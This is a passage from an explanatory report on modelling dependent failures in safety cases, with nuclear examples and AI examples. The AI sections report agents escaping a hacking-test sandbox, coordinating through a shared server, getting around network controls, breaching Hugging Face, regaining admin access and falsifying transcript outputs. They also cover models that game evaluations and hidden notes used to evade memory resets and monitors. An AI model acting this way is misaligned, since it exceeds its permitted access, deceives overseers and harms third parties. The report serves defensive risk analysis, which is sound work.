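| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
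| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training on a bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
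| Checking an answer isn't much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five of the seven conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation threatens both, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

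They also suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often. Suppose the existing technique fails in 10% of cases. Technique A fails in only 5%, but the existing technique fails in all of those cases too. Technique B fails in 20%, independently of the existing one. Adding A leaves a 5% chance that both techniques fail, while adding B leaves a 2% chance, so B is the better addition even though it fails four times as often as A.

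Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not at risk from faked good behaviour or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also shows only which conditions could defeat a technique, not how likely each condition is or how likely the technique is to fail if the condition occurs. Two techniques that share one likely weakness could therefore be a worse pair than two that share four unlikely ones.

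Some of these conditions also persist from case to case, unlike the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If models learn early to fake good behaviour, the problem may affect every model a developer trains in that way. The analysts treated the disputed pump seals at Surry similarly, setting them to either fail or hold throughout each run. An average failure rate would hide the possibility that several techniques fail at once and keep failing.

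### Capabilities that rise together

Shared causes can also help an attacker succeed at several steps. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop report that an AI model's capabilities are probably highly correlated across the steps of a risk scenario. For instance, a model that is good at creating malware is also likely to be good at helping it avoid detection. Yet most current risk models treat their parameters as independent.

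Links of this kind raise the average chance of success, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. They also make large jumps in the chance of success more likely. Suppose each step of a five-step attack now succeeds 30% of the time, and there is a 50% chance that the next model will double the success rate of any given step. If the steps improve together, there is a 50% chance that the attack's probability of success will rise 32-fold. If they improve independently, the chance of a 32-fold rise is about 3%.

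Modelling these links takes a lot of information. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues point out that the extra quantities may be too uncertain for adding them to help. They see this as a practical reason to use fewer parameters. For example, an analyst could replace several estimates with one for the AI model's general skill at cyberattacks, and make the steps depend on it.

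### Evidence that shares a flaw

Dependence between barriers makes harm more likely. A safety case also becomes less reliable when its pieces of evidence depend on each other, whether or not the barriers do. Suppose a developer tests containment and monitoring in the same sandbox, and a configuration error prevents the model under test from using some of its tools. The developer will overestimate both safeguards, even if nothing connects them in the real system, and correcting the error will change only the estimates.

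Conversely, two safeguards may share a serious fault that several sound and separate tests reveal. A reviewer therefore has to ask separately whether the safeguards could fail together and whether the evidence about them could be wrong together.

Safety engineers sometimes use a multi-legged argument, which supports one claim with two separate lines of argument, such as testing and a mathematical analysis of the software. As with N-version programming, the reasoning is that one leg may hold if the other is wrong. Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied such arguments in 2007, using a Bayesian network for an idealised safety system. They found that a second leg can increase confidence in the claim, but in some cases can reduce it even when the leg's findings are entirely favourable.

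Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could make several tests fail for the same reason. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, every test it recognises will make it look safer than it is. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop listed evaluation awareness among their concerns about using test results in risk models.

In an invented example, a developer thinks before testing that a model has a 90% chance of being safe, a 9% chance of being unsafe and behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, and a 1% chance of being unsafe and recognising tests. A safe model passes each test 95% of the time, because it sometimes makes innocent mistakes. An unsafe model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise tests and always passes if it does. For each kind of model, test results are independent of each other.

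The table gives the probability that the model is unsafe after a run of passes. The middle column is for a developer who overlooks evaluation awareness and treats the whole 10% as ordinary unsafe models.

| Tests passed in a row | Unsafe, overlooking awareness | Unsafe, including awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 3.0% |

The first few passes are reassuring because an ordinary unsafe model would probably have failed by then. After four passes, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the model recognises tests. Each further pass slightly increases that doubt, because a model that recognises tests always passes, while a safe model sometimes fails. After 20 passes, the developer should be about as worried as after the first.

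If a model's good behaviour in tests might be misleading, more tests of the same kind cannot remove that doubt, but an argument with a different weakness might. One candidate is an engineering analysis of what the containment allows, whatever the model tries to do. That analysis could also be mistaken, but not because the model's behaviour in tests was misleading.

Using AI models to produce the evidence can create another shared flaw. Jackson and colleagues warn that using language models to estimate risk, as Murray and colleagues have done, is circular, because the estimating models derive from the same architectures as the models being assessed. They add that more capable models may become more aware of how people evaluate them, which could bias their estimates. If a developer tests a model, has a similar model grade the answers and asks a third to estimate the remaining risk, one blind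 spot could undermine all three pieces of evidence in the safety case.

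## Failures that change the stages after them

In a cascade, one failure makes later failures more likely or opens new routes to harm. Accident records may not show whether failures came from a cascade or a common cause, because the failures happen together either way. Repairing the first barrier would make the later failures less likely in a cascade, but it would not remove a common cause.

Suppose the sprinkler in the fire example fails in 1 fire in 100, and the alarm fails in half of those fires but never otherwise. The two might share a power supply that the fire sometimes cuts. In that case, a perfectly reliable sprinkler with its own battery would still leave the alarm silent in 1 fire in 200. Alternatively, when the sprinkler fails, the fire might grow and burn through the alarm's cable half the time. A perfectly reliable sprinkler would then prevent the alarm failures too.

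To test for a cascade, an analyst can imagine preventing the earlier failure and changing nothing else, then ask whether the later failure becomes less likely. The earlier failure must also have some way to affect the later one, such as heat reaching a cable.

### Three assumptions behind an event tree

A cascade can change the probabilities of later events, their order, or which events are possible. Changed probabilities are the easiest to handle because event trees already use conditional probabilities, as they do for the hydrogen fire at Surry. Changes to the order or to which events are possible are harder to handle because the analyst fixes both when drawing the tree.

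| Usual assumption | How a fire could break it |
|---|---|
| Barriers act in a fixed order | The fire may reach the alarm's cable before the alarm sounds or ten minutes after. People get a warning only in the second case, but the tree has one branch for "alarm fails". |
| The accident never returns to an earlier stage | The sprinkler puts out the fire and empties its tank, and then the fire starts again. |
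| Only one system has an accident at a time | The fire spreads next door, where the sprinkler uses the same water main. |

An analyst can handle any of these by adding branches, but the tree grows quickly. Five barriers that each work or fail give at most 32 end states. If the order they act in also matters, there are 120 possible orders and up to 3,840 paths. Two neighbouring plants with five barriers each have 1,024 joint end states, even if the order is fixed.

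### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the grid supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant with six reactors. The three that were running shut down automatically. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment across the site, and five of the six reactors lost all AC power. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 still worked, and workers later connected it to Unit 5. Units 5 and 6 were not damaged, but the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

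The flooding was a common cause failure. The sea reached each unit's equipment directly, so a watertight generator room at Unit 1 would not have kept the water out of Unit 2.

Over the next four days, accidents at some units began to affect their neighbours:

- On 12 March, hydrogen exploded at Unit 1 and damaged cables that workers had laid to bring power to Unit 2.
- On 14 March, an explosion at Unit 3 damaged fire engines and hoses that workers had prepared for pumping seawater into Unit 2.
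- On 15 March, hydrogen from Unit 3 exploded in Unit 4's building, which it had reached through shared ventilation pipes.

These events pass the test for a cascade because, without the explosions at the neighboring units, Unit 2 would have had a better chance of getting power and water in time. But the blast at Unit 1 also knocked open a panel in the wall of Unit 2's building, which probably prevented an explosion there by letting hydrogen escape.

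An event tree for Unit 2 alone could include a branch for workers restoring power from outside, with a probability based on how long it takes to lay cables. It would probably not include an explosion in the building next door while they were working. The cascade also brought hydrogen from a melting core to Unit 4, whose own reactor contained no fuel. An analyst who studied that unit alone would have had no reason to expect this.

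### Assessing several reactors together

Stutzke (2014), in *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Accident Risk*, points out that the NRC and its predecessor had long worried about accidents involving several reactors on one site, but that risk assessments had mainly covered one reactor at a time. Stutzke, who worked at the NRC, wrote that Fukushima had again shown the importance of understanding these accidents, and proposed a way to estimate a whole site's risk from an existing study of one reactor.

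The method separates events that challenge every reactor at once, such as earthquakes, from events that start at one reactor. An accident that starts at one reactor can develop in three ways. A "restricted" sequence damages only that reactor, and a "cascading" sequence damages it and at least one other. In a "propagating" sequence, the reactor where the trouble began escapes core damage but another does not. For a site with n identical reactors, Stutzke derives an upper limit:

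site risk ≤ n × R_common + n² × R_single

R_common is one reactor's risk from events that challenge the whole site, and R_single is its risk from events that start at one reactor. The second term has n² because an accident could start at any of the n reactors and could do n times the harm if it spread to all of them. This assumes harm is proportional to the number of damaged reactors.

For someone living within a mile of Surry's two reactors, Stutzke puts the annual risk of early death at 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor from earthquakes and 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ from fires and other events inside the plant. The limit for the site is:

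2 × 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ + 4 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Even if every accident that started at one reactor spread to the other, earthquakes would still account for about five-sixths of the total. On these figures, Surry's owners would reduce the risk more by protecting the whole site against earthquakes than by separating the reactors from each other.

Real reactors often share equipment, so they don't fit the formula's assumption that they are identical and separate. Stutzke gives the example of a spare diesel generator, like Diesel 3 at Surry, that can supply either of two reactors but not both at once. If a study of one reactor counts on the spare, using the study's results to calculate the risk of the whole site will underestimate it.

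The first term also needs a single-reactor study that accounts for what might happen at neighbouring reactors. In an invented example, an earthquake gives each of two reactors a 10% chance of melting down from its own failures, independently of the other. If only one melts down this way, it has a 25% chance of causing the other to melt down as well.

| | Ignoring the cascade | Including it |
|---|---|---|
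| Expected number of meltdowns | 0.2 | 0.245 |
| Chance that both reactors melt | 1% | 5.5% |

Doubling the result of a study that ignored the neighbouring reactor would underestimate expected harm by about 18%. It would underestimate the chance of a double meltdown by a factor of more than five, which is a much more serious error for a regulator who limits the frequency of very large accidents.

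The Fukushima accident drew attention to these problems but did not settle how to solve them. Nine years later, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessments at Nuclear Facilities* (2020) still placed site-level assessment in its chapter on future developments and research.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Many copies of an AI agent running on shared computers resemble a site of identical reactors in some ways. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face.

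On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. The researchers relied heavily on AI models to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warn that this probably introduced errors. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

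OpenAI had put several barriers in place. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet. The agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages. Monitoring tools could alert staff, who could stop the test. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its public products use, to measure what the models could do without them.

An analyst drawing an event tree beforehand might have given each agent four barriers in a row: isolation from other agents, isolation from the internet, detection by OpenAI, and Hugging Face's own defences. The actual order was more complicated:

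| Date | Barrier | What happened | Effect on later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Detection | Staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop it | Agents continued to misuse the shared server |
| 5–6 July | Repair | Staff replaced the server and closed the weaknesses they knew about | Agents lost their old message board |
| 8 July | Isolation from the internet | Agents got out through the new server | They could look for outside help with their tasks |
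| 8 July | Isolation from each other | Agents found a new way to exchange messages | One agent's discovery became available to many |
| 9 July | Network controls | The controls blocked an agent, which then found a way around them | Agents gained wider internet access |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's defences | One agent found a way to read internal data | Hundreds of others joined in |
| 13 July | Hugging Face's response | Hugging Face locked the agents out | The intrusion ended |
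| 19–20 July | Detection | An alert about other activity led OpenAI to the connection | OpenAI stopped the tests |

This sequence broke all three of the usual assumptions, including the assumption that barriers fail in a fixed order. Agents first reached the internet about 16 hours before the first confirmed message on the new server, and got better access the next day. An analyst would therefore need to ask about the internet barrier both before and after asking about communication.

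The agents also returned to an earlier stage. After spending 11 July attacking Hugging Face, they went back to OpenAI's shared server by 13 July and gained administrator access. A longer feedback loop had begun in May, when agents in training runs used an earlier version of the server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI partly trained the model behind most of the intrusion during that period, and found that training had rewarded some out-of-bounds behaviour, which then became more common. The containment failure in May therefore probably made breakout attempts more frequent in July. In OpenAI's terms, it had weakened alignment training, the safeguard that is supposed to come before containment.

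Finally, many agents were involved at once. METR counts roughly 1,200 that used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 19 July, agents from another OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had stored on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

### How 700 agents came to take part

Communication changed the probabilities at every later stage. Suppose that a break-in requires two discoveries, and that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If the agents are isolated, a single agent has to make both:

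1 − (1 − 0.001²)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0012

If the agents share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.70. The chance that the group makes both is then about 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.49, roughly 400 times the chance without sharing, although no individual agent has become more capable. A safety case that relied on tests of agents working alone would not account for this increase. The interface state after a containment failure should therefore record whether agents can communicate.

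The real agents did combine discoveries. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed that it worked. According to METR, the share of agents on the board who took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. About 700 took part overall.

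Most of them had started from a similar problem. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board and join in.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the group. METR did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack looked useful for their own tasks, and the board's main effect was to make them aware of it.

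This suggests two interventions. Removing the impossible tasks would reduce the number of agents looking for a way out, and separating the agents would limit how far a discovery could spread. In the reactor example, the first corresponds to lowering the 10% chance that a reactor melts on its own, and the second to lowering the 25% chance that it damages its neighbour.

Better detection might also have helped. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier alert does not guarantee an earlier shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and on 27 June the staff who investigated an alert let the test continue. Detection and the decision to stop therefore need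 separate branches.

### Actors that respond to the defences

Just as attackers can switch targets, an attacker or AI agent that finds one route blocked can look for another. Strengthening a barrier therefore changes the actor's behaviour too. Let d stand for the defences and j for a possible route past them:

P(success | d) = the sum, over all routes j, of P(actor takes j | d) × P(j works | d)

For an adaptive actor, both factors depend on d. Suppose attackers use route A in 80% of attempts and succeed 10% of the time, and use route B in the other 20% and succeed 5% of the time. Their overall success rate is 9%. If the defenders close route A completely and the analyst leaves the other numbers unchanged, the predicted rate is 1%. But if all the attackers move to route B, the true rate is 5%, so closing route A reduces the success rate by a factor of 1.8 instead of the predicted 9.

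The repairs of 5 and 6 July show how quickly evidence about a barrier can go out of date. OpenAI records three early attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt server, all of which failed. About 35 hours later, after the tests had resumed, an agent got through. The three failures were evidence that the old route no longer worked, but poor evidence about what many persistent agents would find next.

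It is hard to say how much of this was adaptation, because OpenAI had started new agents on a new server, and some of them may have been searching for the first time. The agent that ran into the network controls on 9 July is a clearer case of adaptation, because it tried to reach the internet, failed, and then found another way.

An actor can respond to a defence that doesn't exist. According to METR, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing their tasks, but believed the scoring program would check how they got the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about the scoring program, so a mistaken belief about one defence led them to attack another company. A model of adaptive behaviour has to include what the actor believes about the defences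 as well as what the defences actually are.

The same belief led agents to tamper with the records of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had replaced the real result of a command with a false one. These were small tests, apparently aimed at the scoring program and not at people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding, which concerns transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the investigation. Either way, a developer who estimates how often monitoring fails should allow for agents that try to change what the monitor sees.

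OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping and independent controls, and argues that a group of agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. More controls should help, but the July agents didn't need to defeat them all at once, because they got past different barriers on different days and kept what they had gained. If five independent barriers each have a 10% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all five fail on the same day is 1 in 100,000. If the agents can keep each success and have 30 days to work on all five, their chance of getting past every barrier is about 80%. Barriers that fail independently in ordinary operation also give limited protection against an actor that can study each one in turn.

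### The case against chains of events

Nancy Leveson, who developed an approach that does not start from a chain of failures, objects that such a chain leaves out feedback and that the analyst largely chooses where it begins. The Hugging Face chain could begin with the impossible tasks, with the training runs in May, or with the decision on 27 June to let a test continue, and each starting point draws attention to a different remedy.

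In Leveson's approach, accidents happen because something fails to keep a system within safe limits. The method for finding these problems in advance is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them.
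2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be unsafe if someone omits it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for the wrong duration.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or prevent a safe one from having its intended effect.

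The diagram can contain loops, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one order of events. It can include managers and commercial pressures as well as software.

Mylius argues that analysts cannot understand a complex system by dividing it into components, because some hazards come from how the components interact. A system can be unsafe even when each component works as its designers intended. The agents' message board supports this, because in May agents exchanged notes using credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. METR notes that the designers of the server software had not specifically set out to stop its users from communicating. A fault tree of the ways the server's parts could break might therefore have missed the problem.

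Mylius applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out its code. The sketch's safeguards include a less capable AI model that monitors the agent, human auditors and regular resets of the agent's memory. STPA turned up several ways for them to fail:

- Staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown, because they are under pressure to finish important research.
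- The agent persuades a human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is safe.
- A software bug makes the memory reset ineffective, and nobody checks whether it worked.
- The agent hides notes in ordinary files and reads them after its memory has been reset.

The last of these resembles what happened at OpenAI less than a year later, when agents in training used shared infrastructure as external memory and other agents came across their notes. Mylius had identified the storage problem using STPA, although the example concerns one agent writing to itself. The delayed shutdown also roughly resembles the decision of 27 June, though OpenAI's report does not attribute that decision to pressure to finish research.

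Two matches do not show that STPA would have prevented the intrusion. Mylius chose the four examples for illustration and acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. A pilot study at Google provides some evidence that the method is worth the effort. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

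### Hazards without frequencies

Probabilistic analysts mainly reply that STPA finds hazards but doesn't estimate how often they will cause harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it helps identify scenarios but not their probabilities. Without a frequency estimate, analysts can't compare a hazard such as "staff delay the shutdown" with a limit of one in ten million per year.

This also makes it harder to choose between repairs. Mylius's model has at least 24 commands, and asking four questions about each gives nearly a hundred entries before anyone looks for causes. Mylius suggests prioritizing the hazards that people consider most serious. But a serious hazard may be very unlikely, and a developer with money for one repair would want to know whether persuaded auditors or delayed shutdowns will cause more harm.

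Supporters of STPA can answer that having no numbers is better than having misleading ones. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system will fail, an assumption that fits general-purpose AI poorly. In July 2026, a precise frequency calculated from a tree that left out communication between agents would have given false confidence.

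STPA also has an advantage when an actor can adapt. It defines a hazard as a state that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, so the analyst doesn't need to predict which route an attacker will choose. The drawback is that the list of hazards, like the worst-case figure for a consequence class, may stay the same even if a developer cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 0.1%.

Mylius proposes using STPA alongside existing safety cases, partly to check for anything they missed. An analyst could use it to find that agents might communicate through a shared server, then add that possibility to a probabilistic model. Someone would still have to estimate how likely such communication was and how much it would change every later stage.

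## Ways to analyse stages that depend on each other

Analysts can deal with dependence between stages in several ways, which range in effort from adding a row to a table to possibly rebuilding part of the system. No single method handles shared causes, cascades and adaptive actors equally well, so a safety case will often need more than one.

### Recording the shared cause

The cheapest remedy is to add the shared cause to the interface state. In the example of the AI agent, that cause is K, the fault in the shared activity log that affects 10% of cases. The containment team can pass on two states instead of one:

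| Interface state | Probability per attempt | Response fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment failed, K present | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Containment failed, K absent | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.00018 |

The last column adds up to 0.030, the true probability that both safeguards fail. The analyst can get the same result by starting the event tree with the question "Is K present?" and drawing the rest of the tree twice. Branching at the start suits a cause that exists before the accident begins, while the interface state suits one that arises during it, such as a fire that cuts the power.

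Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of states, so three attributes give eight states and ten give 1,024. Containment fails in 5.9% of cases, so 10,000 test attempts would produce about 590 failures, fewer than one per state with ten attributes. The analyst then has to drop attributes or merge states that lead to similar results.

This remedy works for any cause that someone can name and check, including a cascade in which the first failure visibly changes the system. It works less well if the check is unreliable. Suppose an audit finds only 80% of the faulty logs, and the analyst treats every other log as complete. The calculated probability that both safeguards fail is then about 0.024, a fifth too low.

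### Bounds that hold under any dependence

An analyst who knows nothing about the shared cause can still limit the damage it could do to the calculation. If two barriers fail with probabilities a and b, then whatever connects them:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The upper one holds because two barriers can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. In the example, the averages are 0.059 and 0.078, so the probability that both fail cannot exceed 0.059, about twice the true value of 0.030.

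If the agent exceeds its scope 100 times a year, the bound allows up to 5.9 double failures a year. That is low enough to show that a developer meets a limit of ten a year, even if the developer doesn't know that K exists, but it can't show that a limit of one a year is met. The upper bound is the failure rate of the better barrier, so it supports a safety claim only if that barrier would be good enough alone.

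Both averages must also come from the same mix of cases, and that mix must match real use. If attackers find inputs that defeat containment more often, the 0.059 rate is wrong and the bound no longer holds.

The corresponding bound for a chain in which every part must work can be useless. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the guaranteed success rate of a chain of m parts is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/m or less. For example, four AI agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks might never all succeed on the same task, because each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks.

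Partial information about the dependence can tighten the bounds, as *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) explains. Bhardwaj and colleagues used data on how often the parts of a four-stage system succeeded on the same tasks. They then calculated the lowest overall success rate consistent with the data. With data on single stages and pairs, this minimum was about 25%. Adding data on groups of three raised it to 41%.

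Analysts can apply the same bounds inside a fault tree. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) does this for a pressure tank and compares the results under independence, mixed dependence and unknown dependence. Earlier work on the same tank found that assuming independence underestimated its probability of failure.

### Linking the fault trees

If two barriers share equipment that appears on the engineering drawings, an analyst can calculate the probability that both fail and doesn't need to bound it. The IAEA says analysts can connect Levels 1 and 2 of a nuclear assessment by building both in one piece of software, or by keeping them separate and transferring the results. Either way, it expects them to carry the dependencies from one level to the other.

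In a single model, a pump failure that appears in two fault trees is the same event in both, so the software counts it only once.

*Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) extends Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2), a method for analysing fault trees that share components. For two such trees, the analyst solves both for each possible combination of the shared components' states. The trees have nothing else in common, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities within each combination. The analyst then weights each product by the probability of its combination and adds up the results.

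In Tolo and Andrews' example, two fault trees share two components. Barrier 1 always fails if component A fails. Barrier 2 cannot fail unless A does, and always fails if A and B both do. The other values here are invented:

| Shared components | Probability | Barrier 1 fails | Barrier 2 fails | Contribution to both failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both failed | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Only A failed | 0.009 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000009 |
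| Only B failed | 0.099 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither failed | 0.891 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that both barriers fail is 0.001. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities, about 0.039 and 0.001, gives 0.00004, which is about 26 times too low.

D2T2 also covers components that affect each other. If one pump fails and a second takes over its load, the extra strain may make the second fail too. The analyst builds a small model of how the two pumps behave over time and puts the resulting joint probabilities into the fault tree. The rest of the tree stays the same, which keeps the work manageable. Tolo and Andrews give no numerical results for the procedure, so their paper does not show how much it would change the risk figure for a real plant.

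In AI safety cases, linked trees suit the software around a model, such as login servers, logs and alert systems, because developers can list these components. They are little help if the agent and its monitor share a blind spot, because a blind spot is not a component that developers can add to both trees.

### Bayesian networks and copulas

A Bayesian network can include a shared cause that the analyst suspects but can't observe. The analyst assigns the cause a probability and revises it as evidence comes in, so each containment failure raises that probability. The network can handle many overlapping causes if someone can fill in the probability tables. In a standard Bayesian network, though, the arrows can't form a loop, so the network that Jackson and colleagues proposed for cyber threats can't directly represent feedback between stages.

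An analyst who can measure how often failures occur together but doesn't know why can instead use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one and has a separate parameter for how strongly they depend on each other. A Gaussian copula treats each barrier as if it had a hidden score, drawn from a bell curve, and failed whenever that score fell below a threshold. The analyst chooses how closely the scores are correlated.

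In the example with K, a correlation of about 0.73 reproduces the true joint probability of 0.030. The earlier fix to containment cut its failure rate from 0.059 to 0.014 and also weakened the link between the safeguards. The copula has no variable for K, so an analyst can't tell from it that the link has weakened. An analyst who enters the new failure rate but keeps the old correlation will calculate a joint probability of about 0.010, three times the true value of 0.0032.

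A copula can also match every available measurement and still be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three components that each succeed 60% of the time, where any two both succeed 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula fitted to those rates gives a 39.2% chance that all three succeed, but the true chance could be as low as 33.0%. More data on single components and pairs would only make the analyst more confident in 39.2%, so finding the error requires measuring all three together.

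The number of settings also grows quickly, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues favour models with few parameters. With n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parameters form 45 pairs. They also form 120 groups of three, and measurements of pairs don't determine what happens in larger groups, as the example with three components shows.

In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) uses a copula when the analyst can defend a particular model of the dependence, and bounds when no such model is available. In an illustrative risk model, ignoring or simplifying the dependence narrowed the range of plausible outcomes. Most AI developers should probably start with bounds, because they have few records of joint failures to justify a copula.

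### Simulating time and feedback

Staff can fail to stop an agent because they are too slow, and the time they have depends on how quickly the agent can do damage. In an invented example, an escaped agent is equally likely to need one, two or four hours to do serious damage, and staff are equally likely to need 45 minutes, 90 minutes or three hours to stop it. Staff are too late in three of the nine combinations. If earlier agents have left notes that halve the time the new agent needs, staff are too late in six, so the same response procedure fails twice as often.

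An analyst can model stages that depend on each other with a dynamic event tree, in which a computer simulates the system over time and branches as events happen. *Safety Graph* (2026) describes a timed event tree in which each barrier's result depends on the system's state when the barrier has to act, and then changes that state for the next barrier. Such a tree could represent the hydrogen fire at Surry, which followed the late start of the sprays.

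The barriers in *Safety Graph* still act in a set order. If the order can vary, or the accident can return to an earlier stage, the analyst needs a more flexible simulation. Jackson and colleagues suggest agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates attackers and defenders who respond to each other. This can represent an attacker who switches routes, but the analyst must specify how the attacker chooses routes. A mistake there could affect the result more than any of the probabilities.

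Simulation also takes a lot of computation. If the simulated accident can branch two ways every hour, one day gives nearly 17 million paths. An analyst can sample paths at random, but a one-in-ten-million outcome will appear on average once in ten million runs unless the analyst deliberately samples rare paths more often. Jackson and colleagues point out that modelling time and feedback also adds parameters and uncertainty. A developer can instead keep a simple model and update it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough resources to keep up with new risks.

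Shared causes of failure remain a problem in these models. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) offers a first approach based on shocks, events that can disable several components at once. It leaves several questions open about how to model such failures over time.

### Requirements that do not rest on a probability

Engineers can also remove a dependence between stages. The IAEA requires the levels of defence in a nuclear plant to be independent as far as practicable. It also requires operators to use deterministic analysis, which tests a design against fixed rules, alongside probabilistic analysis.

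In the example with K, the developer could give the response staff a separate log. Suppose this log has gaps just as often as the first one, but the gaps in one log are unrelated to those in the other. Response still fails in 7.8% of cases, but a containment failure no longer makes this more likely. The probability that both safeguards fail is now:

0.059 × 0.078 ≈ 0.0046

This figure was wrong in the original safety case, but it is correct now because the developer has changed the system to fit the calculation.

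An inspector doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to check that the logs run on different machines. Separation also protects against unknown faults that would have affected both safeguards through the shared log, but not against a bug in both logs, which is likely if the same software writes them. The main drawback is the engineering work of building and maintaining the second log.

The IAEA uses a stricter standard, called practical elimination, for accident sequences that could cause a large or early radioactive release which nobody could reasonably mitigate. The designer has to show either that such a sequence is physically impossible, which avoids probabilities altogether, or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

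An AI developer could meet the first option for some risks by disconnecting test machines from every network. Partial disconnection is much weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through the server that supplied their software, so the requirement has to cover permitted connections too. But an agent with no connections can do much less useful work.

Touzet and colleagues see a model's opacity as an obstacle to fixed guarantees about its behaviour. Opacity matters much less for rules about which machines the model can reach. Such rules also hold up better against adaptive actors, because a missing connection stays missing whatever the agent tries. They offer no protection on routes they don't cover.

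### Testing a barrier on the failures of another

A developer can avoid much of this modelling by measuring how often a later barrier fails when the earlier one has already failed. In the example with K, this gives a failure rate of 0.51 for response instead of 0.078.

The developer has to leave containment on, collect the cases that get past it, and test response on those. The staff should have the same incomplete logs they would have in a real incident, and the agent should keep whatever access it has gained. K is present in 85% of the cases that get past working containment. If the developer instead disables containment and sends every case to the response staff, K will be present in the usual 10% of cases and the test will give 0.078 again.

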